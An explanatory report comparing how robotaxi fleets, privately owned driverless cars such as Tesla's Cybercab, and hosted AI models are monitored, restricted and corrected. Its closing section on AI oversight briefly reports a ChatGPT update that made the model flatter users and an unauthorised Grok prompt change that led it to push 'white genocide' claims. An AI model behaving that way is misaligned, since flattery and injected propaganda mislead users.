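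| What happens meanwhile | The authority can restrict the cars at once | The company decides whether to restrict them |
| Who must then prove what | The company must show that the cars are safe | NHTSA must show that the cars are defective |

NHTSA can still get a recall quickly if the manufacturer agrees to one. In 2023, Tesla agreed to recall FSD Beta 13 days after the agency asked it to, but owners could keep using the software until the update arrived.

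California also has some power over Tesla, but not over how people use Full Self-Driving (FSD). In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and FSD had misled buyers, and it threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state. The DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing, and the case did not change how cars already on the road drove.

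### Ownership, permits and the missing driver

A Waymo car differs from a privately owned Tesla in that a company runs it, nobody supervises from the driver's seat, and California requires a permit. Looking at cars that have only some of these features helps show which of them give the state the power to stop the cars.

Mercedes-Benz offers private buyers a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot. It does all the driving in slow highway traffic, and the person at the wheel may look away until the car signals them to take over. In June 2023 the California DMV gave Mercedes-Benz a permit that limited the system to certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 mph. The state could later tighten these conditions, even though private customers could own the cars.

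When Tesla's ride service began in San Francisco in 2025, the company ran the cars, but an employee supervised FSD from the driver's seat, so the DMV had no driverless permit to restrict.

| | A human supervises the driving | The software drives unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs the car | Tesla's San Francisco service in 2025: no driverless permit | Waymo: permit |
| A private person owns the car | Tesla with FSD: no driverless permit | Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot: permit |

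In all four cases, the need for a permit depends on whether a human supervises, and who owns the car makes no difference.

Governments also differ in their power over Waymo's fleet, although it is equally centralised in California, Arizona, Florida and Texas. The California DMV has no authority outside the state, so Waymo's decision to stop freeway trips in Phoenix and Miami was voluntary. A 2025 Texas law requires driverless operators to hold a state authorisation, which would give the state some power over Waymo's cars in Austin.

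NHTSA has no more power to pause Waymo than to pause Tesla. During the school bus investigation, the agency could demand records, but Waymo's cars kept driving near Austin's schools.

California requires the permit because the car has no human driver. When a human is driving, the state can test and license that person, and take the licence away. Licensing works for a reckless motorist but is nearly useless against a software fault, because each owner has done nothing wrong until their own car misbehaves. California could close this gap by requiring permits for driver assistance as well, but it would then have to review lane-keeping and cruise control systems from almost every carmaker, most of which do much less than FSD.

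Central operation makes a stop order easier to carry out. Waymo can tell its whole fleet to avoid freeways and check that every car has obeyed. If the DMV narrowed the permit for Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz would have to change the software in customers' cars, and some of those customers might want their money back. These complications would probably delay a restriction by only days or weeks, while NHTSA's investigation of FSD has taken years.

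### The cost of stopping early

A regulator that can act before the evidence is complete will sometimes stop a system that is safer than the alternative. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. If those figures held on freeways, a ban could cause more injuries by moving some passengers into cars with human drivers.

Waymo's low average crash rate is weak evidence of how safe its cars are in construction zones, because it covers all the miles they have driven with no human behind the wheel, and most of those have been on ordinary streets. The people most at risk in a construction zone are workers on foot, who didn't choose to ride in the car, and one mistake at speed could kill several of them.

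California limited the disruption by making the restriction narrow. Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, and its cars can still serve the same cities on surface streets, though some trips take longer. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. A regulator that can remove one kind of road from a permit can justify acting on weaker evidence than one that must either do nothing or close the business.

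Defect law makes the opposite mistake, leaving a faulty system in use, more likely. It protects a maker from losing a product over a few ambiguous crashes, which matters when millions of people have paid for it. But if FSD turns out to have a defect in poor visibility, drivers will have been exposed to it for the whole investigation. A fault that is rare in each car can still cause many crashes across 3.2 million cars.

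### Approval in Europe, Britain and China

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The requirement covers both driver assistance and driverless systems. A national authority checks the type, usually with a testing laboratory's help, and its approval is normally valid in every member state. Since September 2024, United Nations Regulation 171 has set requirements for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It requires makers to monitor these systems in use and report serious safety events to the authority.

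A European regulator can keep a system like FSD from private owners until its maker shows that it meets the rules. Once the cars are on the road, authorities can demand corrections, restrict sales or require a recall, but they have to assess the risk first. Authorities have the most power before sale, when they have the least evidence from ordinary driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in a way that suits both fleets and private cars. For each type of self-driving vehicle, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator must also oversee any journeys the vehicle makes with nobody in charge on board. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo might, or a taxi firm could operate cars that run another company's software.

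In Britain, the government can suspend or withdraw a self-driving car's authorisation even if the car is privately owned, so a regulator's power to stop it doesn't depend on finding a fleet owner. But the scheme covers only vehicles that can drive themselves without human monitoring, so a private Tesla that needs constant supervision falls outside it, much as in California. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

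China regulates the updates themselves. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance or automated driving. Carmakers must file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out, and an update that changes important technical features may need new approval. If an update repairs a defect, the carmaker must follow the recall procedure and may not use a routine update to hide the problem.

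These rules apply to privately owned cars with driver assistance. They let Chinese regulators examine a change before release and make it harder for a carmaker to test unfinished software on its customers. They also delay urgent repairs, because the carmaker has to complete the paperwork before it can send the fix.

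## What can go wrong when one operator runs every car?

The cars in a centrally operated fleet share software, a connection to the operator and a pool of remote staff. If one of these fails, many cars can stop or malfunction at the same time, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

### How shared faults change the odds

If each car in a fleet of 4,000 has a 0.001 probability of failing on any given day, and the cars fail independently, the number of failures per day follows a binomial distribution. Its mean is 4,000 × 0.001 = 4, and its standard deviation is √(4,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 2.

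Now suppose the only possible failure is one shared fault that stops all 4,000 cars at once and has the same daily probability, 0.001. The mean number of cars stopped per day is still 4, but the standard deviation is 4,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 126.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per day | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 126 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 1.8% | 99.9% |
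| Chance of 20 or more failures in a day | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A crew that can tow ten cars a day could keep up with the independent faults on all but about one day a year. After the shared fault, it would need 400 days to collect every car.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two cars' failures, the variance is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. When *ρ* is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 13, more than six times its value for independent cars.

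A regulator can't tell from an average failure rate which kind of fleet it is dealing with. A good record may not help much either, because the fleet with the shared fault has a 48% chance of running for two years without a failure.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

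Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, the car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They cause little delay when one traffic light fails. During the blackout, many cars needed answers at once, and from about 5 pm requests far exceeded their usual volume. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion.

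A small increase in requests can suddenly overwhelm the agents who answer them. For example, if 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 140 a minute. Cars hardly wait at 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the queue grows by ten cars every minute until so many are waiting that few are left to send new requests.

The driving software mostly worked, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that the failure was in operational management, not in the cars' software.

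Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, some with ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, up to about 64 stops, somebody had to go and move the car.

A few of the stopped cars seriously disrupted the emergency response. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that reached its destination 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in the way. Another car blocked a unit on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. A third blocked crews heading for the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it themselves.

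City staff also struggled to reach anyone at Waymo. The company's hotline for first responders was supposed to be the backup when a car got stuck, but it failed along with the system it was backing up. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests from its cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

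Suspending a service stops new trips but doesn't clear a car that is already stuck in a junction. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can react earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. These changes are sensible, but they address only power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, cars got stuck because of flooded streets.

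California's more general rules require robotaxi companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Both rules would have helped in December, though a car boxed in by traffic can't leave even when instructed to.

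### Baidu's outage in Wuhan

Waymo's San Francisco failure began with the power grid, but a failure in Wuhan, China, seems to have started inside the operator's system. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars were affected.

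Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Nobody answered the passenger's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

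Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. His explanation fits the automated message but is still an informed guess. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

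China's response also affected companies whose cars had not stopped. In April, it suspended new permits for driverless cars and ordered a safety review of the whole industry. It slowly began issuing permits again after the review ended in late June.

### Private cars that take the same update

Private owners don't depend on a remote agent to cross a junction, but their cars can still fail together if they install the same faulty update. WardsAuto reported that some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an over-the-air infotainment update on 10 October 2025. Their cars then began to lose power, in some cases while moving.

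NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) explains that the update could disrupt communication between the module that connects the car to outside networks and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor might then reset during a journey, and the car would lose power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 cars, more than five times as many as in Waymo's fleet. The manufacturer knew of no crashes or injuries.

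Customers had been contacting the manufacturer, FCA US, since 10 October. Its safety office opened an investigation on 14 October, the day NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 complaints. The company declared a defect two days later. It changed a setting on its servers as an interim remedy. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) reported that undoing the update restored the cars, but by then many owners had already taken theirs to a dealer, often on a tow truck.

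Tesla handled a faulty update much better in October 2021. Late on a Saturday, it released new software to the drivers testing an early version of FSD. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the fault appeared when one of the car's two computer chips woke from a low-power state. The software that interprets video then ran unevenly and could wrongly calculate that another vehicle was getting closer, causing the car to sound a collision warning or brake for no reason.

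Customers began reporting this on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it restored an older version or switched off automatic braking and collision warnings. Tesla released a corrected version on Monday, and by Friday all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but some drivers had gone without automatic braking in the meantime.

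The main difference from a fleet is that individual owners install updates at different times. Some cars therefore remain dangerous for longer when an update repairs a fault, but fewer cars receive a faulty update before the maker withdraws it. If half of all owners would install a faulty version over seven days, in equal numbers each day, and the maker withdraws it after one day, about 7% of the cars will have it. A fleet operator that updates every car within a day would have put the fault in all of them by then.

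### What a driver at the wheel changes

A human driver can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out without asking anyone, follow a police officer's hand signals, and move out of the way of an ambulance. People do these things imperfectly, and plenty of congestion in San Francisco had nothing to do with Waymo. But human drivers don't depend on a shared call centre, so a backlog there can't stop them all at once.

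Drivers can also limit the harm from a software fault that their cars share. If an update makes 4,000 supervised cars miss the same kind of red light, and each driver independently catches the mistake 99% of the time, about 40 cars run the light instead of all 4,000.

That example depends heavily on the assumption that the drivers are independent. But they all get the same warnings on the same kind of screen, and they may all have learned to trust software that usually works. If a maker removes a warning chime, every driver supervises a little less well at the same time.

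Drivers can do little about some faults. A Wrangler driver whose car lost power could perhaps steer to the roadside but could not restart the processor. When a Tesla braked without cause, the driver might not have had time to prevent a rear-end collision.

### Attacks on the update and command channels

So far the shared faults have been accidental, but someone who gained control of the channel to the cars could cause one deliberately, without waiting for unusual conditions.

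Both fleets and private cars have such channels. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile connection of a Jeep Cherokee to interfere with its transmission while a journalist was driving it on a highway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners the software fix on USB sticks. In 2017 the researcher Jason Hughes found flaws in Tesla's servers that let him send commands to any Tesla whose identification number he knew. He demonstrated this from his home in North Carolina by moving a car in California. Hughes reported the flaws to Tesla, which fixed them.

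To protect updates, the maker usually signs each one with a secret key, and the car won't install anything without a valid digital signature. This stops an outsider who intercepts the connection, but not a thief who has the key or an employee who can slip harmful code into an update before the maker signs it.

The commands sent to the cars need protection too. Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but don't steer them, so an intruder posing as an agent would have less power than one who could replace the driving software. Bad advice can still be dangerous, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed. California's emergency zones are another possible target, since a convincing false order might clear a district of robotaxis or send them all onto the same few streets.

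A channel that can stop every car within minutes is very useful to a regulator, but it is just as useful to an attacker. Private cars avoid this risk only if they have no such channel, in which case their maker can't fix them remotely.

### The operator's reasons to keep running

A single company decides whether the whole fleet stays on the road, and it earns money from every ride. At half a million rides a week and a hypothetical $20 fare, stopping everywhere for a day would cost Waymo about $1.4 million. Pausing one city for an hour would cost far less, but frequent pauses would make the service unreliable while the company is trying to expand it.

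Much of the harm from continuing service falls on other people, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. It didn't explain the delay in its account, and confusion is at least as likely a reason as money. Waymo more clearly chose to continue when it refused to suspend service around Austin's schools, although it argued that its cars were already safer than human drivers.

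Companies also have commercial reasons to pause service. Cruise lost its permits and then its business. Campbell reported that Waymo paused service in San Francisco during a storm in November 2026, after its cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo paused service across the Bay Area before the next storm. These reasons are strongest when a failure is likely to be public. The city still can't see how long most of the December stops lasted or where they happened, because Waymo treats its detailed records as confidential. SFMTA has asked the utilities commission to reject such confidentiality claims.

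Carmakers face similar pressure to keep selling faulty software. But the owner of a Wrangler that kept losing power could decide to stop driving it, whatever the manufacturer thought.

### Staged rollout, rollback and driving offline

The simplest protection against a harmful update is to send it to a few cars first. If 40 of the 4,000 cars get it, a fault that shows up immediately can stop only those 40. Tesla's limited release in 2021 worked this way. In early 2023, a recall of the same driving software covered 31 times as many cars as that release.

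A small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault has a 0.001 chance of appearing in each car each day, a week-long trial of 40 cars has only a 24% chance of revealing it. With 400 cars the chance rises to 94%, but ten times as many cars are at risk. Waymo's school bus fault came with a release in August 2025, and engineers traced the cause only in October. Staged rollout also delays urgent repairs, and it doesn't help with an overloaded call centre.

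Rollback means returning a car's software to the previous version. A car can keep the old software in a separate part of its memory, test the new version at startup, and switch back automatically if the test fails. This works well for an update that won't start or can't communicate with the rest of the car. Software that runs normally but misjudges school buses would pass the test, so somebody has to notice the problem and order the rollback, as OpenAI did with a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025. Rolling back may also restore a fault that the new version was meant to fix.

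Cars also need a safe way to behave when nobody answers. Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic lanes. Stopping in the lane may be a reasonable last resort for one car, but it is a poor one when a hundred cars do it on the same evening. Pulling over is harder, though, and an elevated road may have no room for it.

The alternative is to let cars continue without a connection. Waymo's cars would have caused less trouble in December if they had crossed more of the junctions where the traffic lights were out without requesting confirmation. But those checks exist to catch mistakes, and an operator can't restrict a car it can't reach. A compromise could let a disconnected car drive for a few more minutes to find a parking space.

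### The UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

Two United Nations regulations require carmakers to plan for some of these dangers. In the European Union they have applied to all new cars since July 2024. One of them, Regulation 155, covers cybersecurity. Under it, a carmaker must assess how attackers could reach its vehicles, including through its own servers and update system, protect against those attacks, and keep watching for new ones after the cars are sold. An approval authority checks the company's procedures as well as the vehicle.

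Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates against tampering, record which versions each type of vehicle uses, and check whether a change affects the vehicle's approval. If an installation fails or stops partway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

That last requirement concerns installation, so it might not catch an update that installs correctly and then causes trouble on the road. The United States doesn't apply either regulation, and NHTSA's guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. Neither regulation sets a minimum number of people to respond to a robotaxi company's cars or answer its phone during a power cut.

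## What if the buyer owns the car but the maker controls it?

The owner of an ordinary Tesla can switch off the driving software and take the wheel. On 13 November 2026 Tesla began inviting private customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. Until then, Tesla had used the Cybercab only in its robotaxi service. No company has sold such a car to the public before, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*.

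A Cybercab's buyer owns the car, but Tesla decides where it can drive and whether it moves at all. One company both owns and controls a Waymo robotaxi, so it is harder to tell whether ownership or control makes that car easier to correct.

### The terms of sale

The Cybercab costs $29,990, plus $299 a month for Tesla's Autonomy Subscription. The subscription fees come to $17,641 over five years, according to iMagazine's *Elon Musk sprzedaje Cybercaba, a właściwie* (2026). An owner who cancels FSD on another Tesla can still drive the car, but a Cybercab without a subscription can't use public roads, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). A licensed driver can use the touchscreen to reposition the Cybercab at about 2 mph, but only with a subscription.

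Even when the owner has paid the fees, a Cybercab drives only inside areas that Tesla has approved. Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* lists parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla may redraw the areas at any time, and private cars may be limited to a smaller area than its robotaxis.

*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes how the sales agreements also restrict what owners do with the car. Owners who sell it without Tesla's permission face a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Owners generally can't lend the car unless they ride along, and they can't earn money from rides or deliveries without Tesla's authorisation. iMagazine reports that Tesla may also suspend the subscription of an owner who tints the windows, wraps the body or has the wheels changed outside an authorised workshop.

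Tesla planned to deliver the first Cybercabs in Austin in December 2026 (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that the company would sell "a few" that month but had not finished the software. Tesla staff can move a stuck robotaxi remotely, but the tool for owners to rescue a stuck car was not ready (Modern Robotics, 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*).

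*Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Musk as expecting the missing software within "a week or two". Musk also said he hated losing bets, referring to the YouTuber Marques Brownlee's promise to shave his head if Tesla sold a Cybercab for $30,000 or less before 2027. He added that Tesla wanted to be cautious about safety, and selling only a few cars does limit the possible harm. Even so, a bet is a bad reason to hurry software that owners need when their car gets stuck.

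### Other plans for private driverless cars

Tesla also plans to let customers' existing cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027. Owners would do this by adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, and only where that service already runs (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

Such a car could change category within a day. While its owner supervises it on the way to work, Tesla has to report only the more serious crashes. If it then carries strangers with nobody at the wheel, it comes under the stricter reporting rules for driverless cars. Tesla would be responsible for the driving on those later trips, but might have to rely on the owner to have noticed a worn tyre beforehand.

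Lucid, a smaller American electric carmaker, announced plans in October 2025 to sell private buyers a Level 4 car using Nvidia's driving technology. Claims Journal reported in March 2026 that Lucid is also turning to subscriptions, with a price that depends on the self-driving capability a customer chooses. If Lucid keeps the steering wheel in the car, an owner who stops paying will still be able to drive it manually.

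### Title and control in the six steps

Most of the work of correcting a Cybercab would not involve its owner.

| Step | What Tesla can or must do without the owner | What private title changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Collect data from the car and handle its requests for help | The car is parked at home, where no fleet mechanic inspects it |
| Report | Report crashes under the rules for driverless cars | Tesla must also write to owners about a recall |
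| Decide | Declare a defect, with or without pressure from NHTSA | Very little |
| Restrict | Shrink the map or stop the car | The owner bears most of the cost |
| Repair | Send new software | A new part requires access to the owner's car |
| Verify | Check each car's software version and later driving | Tesla has to keep track of second-hand owners |

Who owns the car matters most when it needs new parts or cannot be repaired. NHTSA is still examining whether Tesla was right to certify that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. If the agency finds that the car falls short and orders a recall, Tesla will have to repair the privately owned cars, replace them or refund their owners, but it could park the ones it owns.

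Ownership also affects how much money a company loses when it restricts a car. At the hypothetical $20 fare used earlier, Waymo loses about $320 in revenue for each day it stops a car. If Tesla stopped a private Cybercab and refunded that day's subscription, it would lose about $10. Tesla should therefore be more willing to stop private cars on weak evidence than its own robotaxis. It would also have less reason to return private cars to the road quickly, although it would still want to avoid angering customers and losing sales.

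A government's power to restrict the car may depend on how the owner uses it. Muller points out that it is unclear how governments will regulate personally owned robotaxis. The Texas authorisation law of 2025 was written for vehicles that carry passengers or goods commercially, so it may not apply to a Cybercab that only takes its owner to the shops.

### The safety case for maker control

The main weakness of over-the-air recalls is that some owners never install the update, and maker control would remove it. Tesla could keep a Cybercab parked until it had the fix, so an owner who ignored the prompt would lose the use of the car but would not endanger anyone.

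Tesla could also respond to a local danger as Waymo does, by keeping all its cars out of a flooded district. Owners could not override the restriction to get to work on time, or turn off a new safety setting in a menu, as Tesla let drivers do after the Autopilot recall.

Some of the limits on modifications have a safety purpose too. The Cybercab depends on its cameras, and a badly applied wrap could cover one. Wheels of the wrong size could affect how the car measures its speed. An independent workshop could probably avoid both problems if Tesla published the specifications and a test to run after the work. Safety is therefore a better reason to set standards for repairs than to reserve them for authorised workshops.

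The resale penalty is harder to justify on safety grounds. Tesla put a similar $50,000 penalty in early contracts for the Cybertruck, a pickup with a steering wheel and pedals, to stop buyers from reselling it at a profit. Tesla does need to know who has each Cybercab so it can contact them about recalls, but it could require sellers to report the buyer's name instead.

### What the owner can lose

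A maker that can remotely stop a dangerous car can also stop one whose owner has a billing dispute. If a Cybercab owner's card fails, or the owner disagrees with Tesla about a window tint, Tesla could disable the car, and the owner might have no way to get to work. The owner would still be paying for insurance and perhaps a loan.

A change of map could have the same effect. If Tesla dropped a neighbourhood because of a difficult junction, people who live there would own a car that can't reach their homes. Even a small restriction can make a car much less useful. A Cybercab passenger in Austin spent 70 minutes on what should have been a 10-minute trip because the car couldn't use highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). That passenger can order a different company's car next time, but someone who bought a Cybercab has already spent $29,990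 on it.

The owner also has no other supplier. Tesla can raise the subscription price with 30 days' notice, and it treats continued use of the service as agreement to any new rules. Musk has called $299 too high and suggested about $115, which would help owners but would still be Tesla's decision.

Safety doesn't require all these terms. In its Irish agreement for supervised FSD, Tesla (2026) promises 14 days' notice before it cancels a subscription without cause and a refund for the unused period, but Cybercab owners get no partial refund, even when Tesla ends their access. A law could let makers stop a car at once for a safety fault, but require notice and an independent appeal before they stop one over money or resale. Regulators would have to watch for makers that described a commercial dispute as a safety problem, so each safety stop would need a recorded reason.

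### Who is responsible for a crash?

With supervised FSD, Tesla makes the driver responsible for safe operation. In a dispute with a subscriber, Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment. This arrangement assumes that the driver can intervene, but a person in a Cybercab has no brake pedal.

Tesla nevertheless requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance. Muller reports that it is unclear which insurers will cover the cars, or how Tesla and the owner would share liability. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the "automated driving system" the operator for traffic offences. If the buyer owns the car but only subscribes to the software, the system's owner is probably Tesla, though the wording is open to dispute. The law also doesn't settle who compensates an injured person.

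Responsibility for maintenance may also be unclear. iMagazine reports that the subscription includes camera cleaning, but EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) lists cleaning among the costs left to the owner. After a crash involving a dirty camera, the owner and Tesla could blame each other.

The cost of a crash should fall mainly on whoever could have prevented it. If a software error caused the crash, Tesla should bear most of the cost, because the owner can't inspect the code or postpone a bad update. If owners' insurers pay instead, Tesla has less financial reason to find the fault. Owners should remain responsible for what they control, such as replacing a tyre when the car displays a warning.

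Disputes over these cars may also produce little public evidence. Tesla's purchase terms keep safety lawsuits out of court unless the buyer opts out by letter within 30 days, and few buyers know they can, according to *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (Chemello, 2026). A pedestrian hit by a Cybercab has signed no such agreement and can still sue. The Florida case in which a hacker recovered Tesla's missing crash data involved two people outside the car.

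### When the maker drops the car

Owners often keep a car longer than its maker wants to support the software, and sometimes longer than the maker exists. Fisker, an American electric carmaker, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. A leasing company agreed to buy about 3,000 of its unsold Ocean SUVs, mainly to rent to ride-hailing drivers in New York. Fisker then disclosed that it could not move the cars' data connection to the buyer's server. The leasing company agreed to pay up to $2.5 million more for continued technical support.

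Under US law, a maker that seeks bankruptcy protection to reorganise keeps its recall duties. But somebody still has to pay engineers to write the fix and keep a server running to deliver it. Fisker Ocean owners could keep driving during the legal dispute because their cars had steering wheels, which an autonomous car may not have.

A healthy company can also leave old hardware behind. From 2016 to early 2024, Tesla sold "Full Self-Driving Capability" for up to $15,000, promising that updates would make the car fully autonomous, according to Electrek. Tesla has since acknowledged that cars with its older Hardware 3 computer cannot support unsupervised driving. In October 2026, shareholders asked when owners would learn whether they could get a free upgrade. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla did not answer, though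 it answered other questions that had less support.

Those owners have not received what they paid for, but they can still drive their cars. The danger is greater if a maker stops fixing an old system but still lets it drive. A Cybercab with no subscription stays parked, which is safe for everyone else, but one that stays connected and gets no more software fixes could keep carrying its owner for years past new kinds of road signs that it may not recognize.

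A fleet operator can avoid this by retiring the cars, much as a developer can retire a hosted model. When Waymo replaced its Chrysler Pacifica minivans with newer Jaguars in 2023, it had no customers to compensate and left no minivans on the road with unmaintained software. General Motors likewise left no private owner with a car that wouldn't start when it gave up on Cruise's robotaxi business.

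Tesla could give Cybercab owners similar protection by promising to provide fixes for a minimum number of years and then offer to buy the cars back at a set price. To protect owners if it went bankrupt, it would have to set money aside and arrange in advance for another company to run the servers. It could also let the 2 mph touchscreen mode work without a subscription, so that owners could at least move an unsupported Cybercab onto a tow truck.

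## How are hosted AI models monitored and corrected?

OpenAI's customers don't have to install anything when the company changes ChatGPT. A robotaxi operator has slightly more work, because each car has to download the new software and may be carrying a passenger when the update becomes available.

### What a developer can see and change

Developers can monitor a hosted model through its logs, as robotaxi operators monitor their cars through telemetry. Every request arrives over a network, so the developer can store it with the answer, the account and the time. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

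A chat log usually contains less about consequences than a self-driving car's log does. A Waymo car records the collision that follows its mistake, but when a chatbot gives somebody bad medical advice, the log may end with the advice. Logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are more complete because they include each command and its result.

Nobody can read all these logs, so developers use classifiers, which are programs that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. This is hard because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations in a day are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 950 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, far too many for staff to read. If a slower, more careful classifier then rechecks the flagged conversations, catching 95% of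 the dangerous ones and wrongly keeping 1% of the harmless ones, about 1,900 remain, and nearly half of them are dangerous. Staff could read those, though the two classifiers would have missed about 100 dangerous conversations.

Once the developer has found a problem, it can choose among several corrections.

| Correction | What it can fix | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with a classifier | A known type of harmful request or answer | Before the user sees the answer | Misses new types and blocks some harmless requests |
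| Suspend an account | Misuse by one customer | Minutes after the decision | The customer can open another account |
| Change the instructions | Tone, forbidden topics, use of a tool | Hours | The model may not follow them reliably |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A fault that a recent update introduced | About a day | Older faults remain |
| Train and release a new version | A fault in what the model has learned | Weeks or months | The new version may have new faults |
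| Retire the model | Any fault in that model | Immediately, if the developer gives no notice | Users lose a model they may depend on |

The instructions in the table are the system prompt, text that the developer puts before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Changing the prompt resembles one of Waymo's interim remedies because it leaves the faulty model in place. The developer can do this quickly, without retraining the model, but a bad change spreads just as quickly. In May 2025, according to the AI company xAI, somebody there changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things.

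A repair to a hosted model is easier to check than a repair to a self-driving car. A developer can send the exact request that went wrong to the corrected model a thousand times, while Waymo can repeat a school bus's arrival at a junction only in simulation. Many attempts are needed because a model can answer the same request differently each time. However, repeating old requests doesn't show how the model will handle new ones.

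### What a developer can't see

Some business customers, such as hospitals and banks, arrange for the developer not to keep their data. A classifier can still check their requests as they arrive, but engineers who discover a new kind of fault months later can't search those customers' past conversations for it. A robotaxi company can search all its cars' records because it is also the cars' only customer.

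Businesses can also choose a fixed, dated version of a model so that a change that improves the model in general doesn't break software they have built around it. A business using a dated version of GPT-4o would have avoided the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but it would also have missed any repair that came only in a later version. Fixed versions have the same advantage and drawback as private cars that update at different times, although the developer can eventually shut the old version down.

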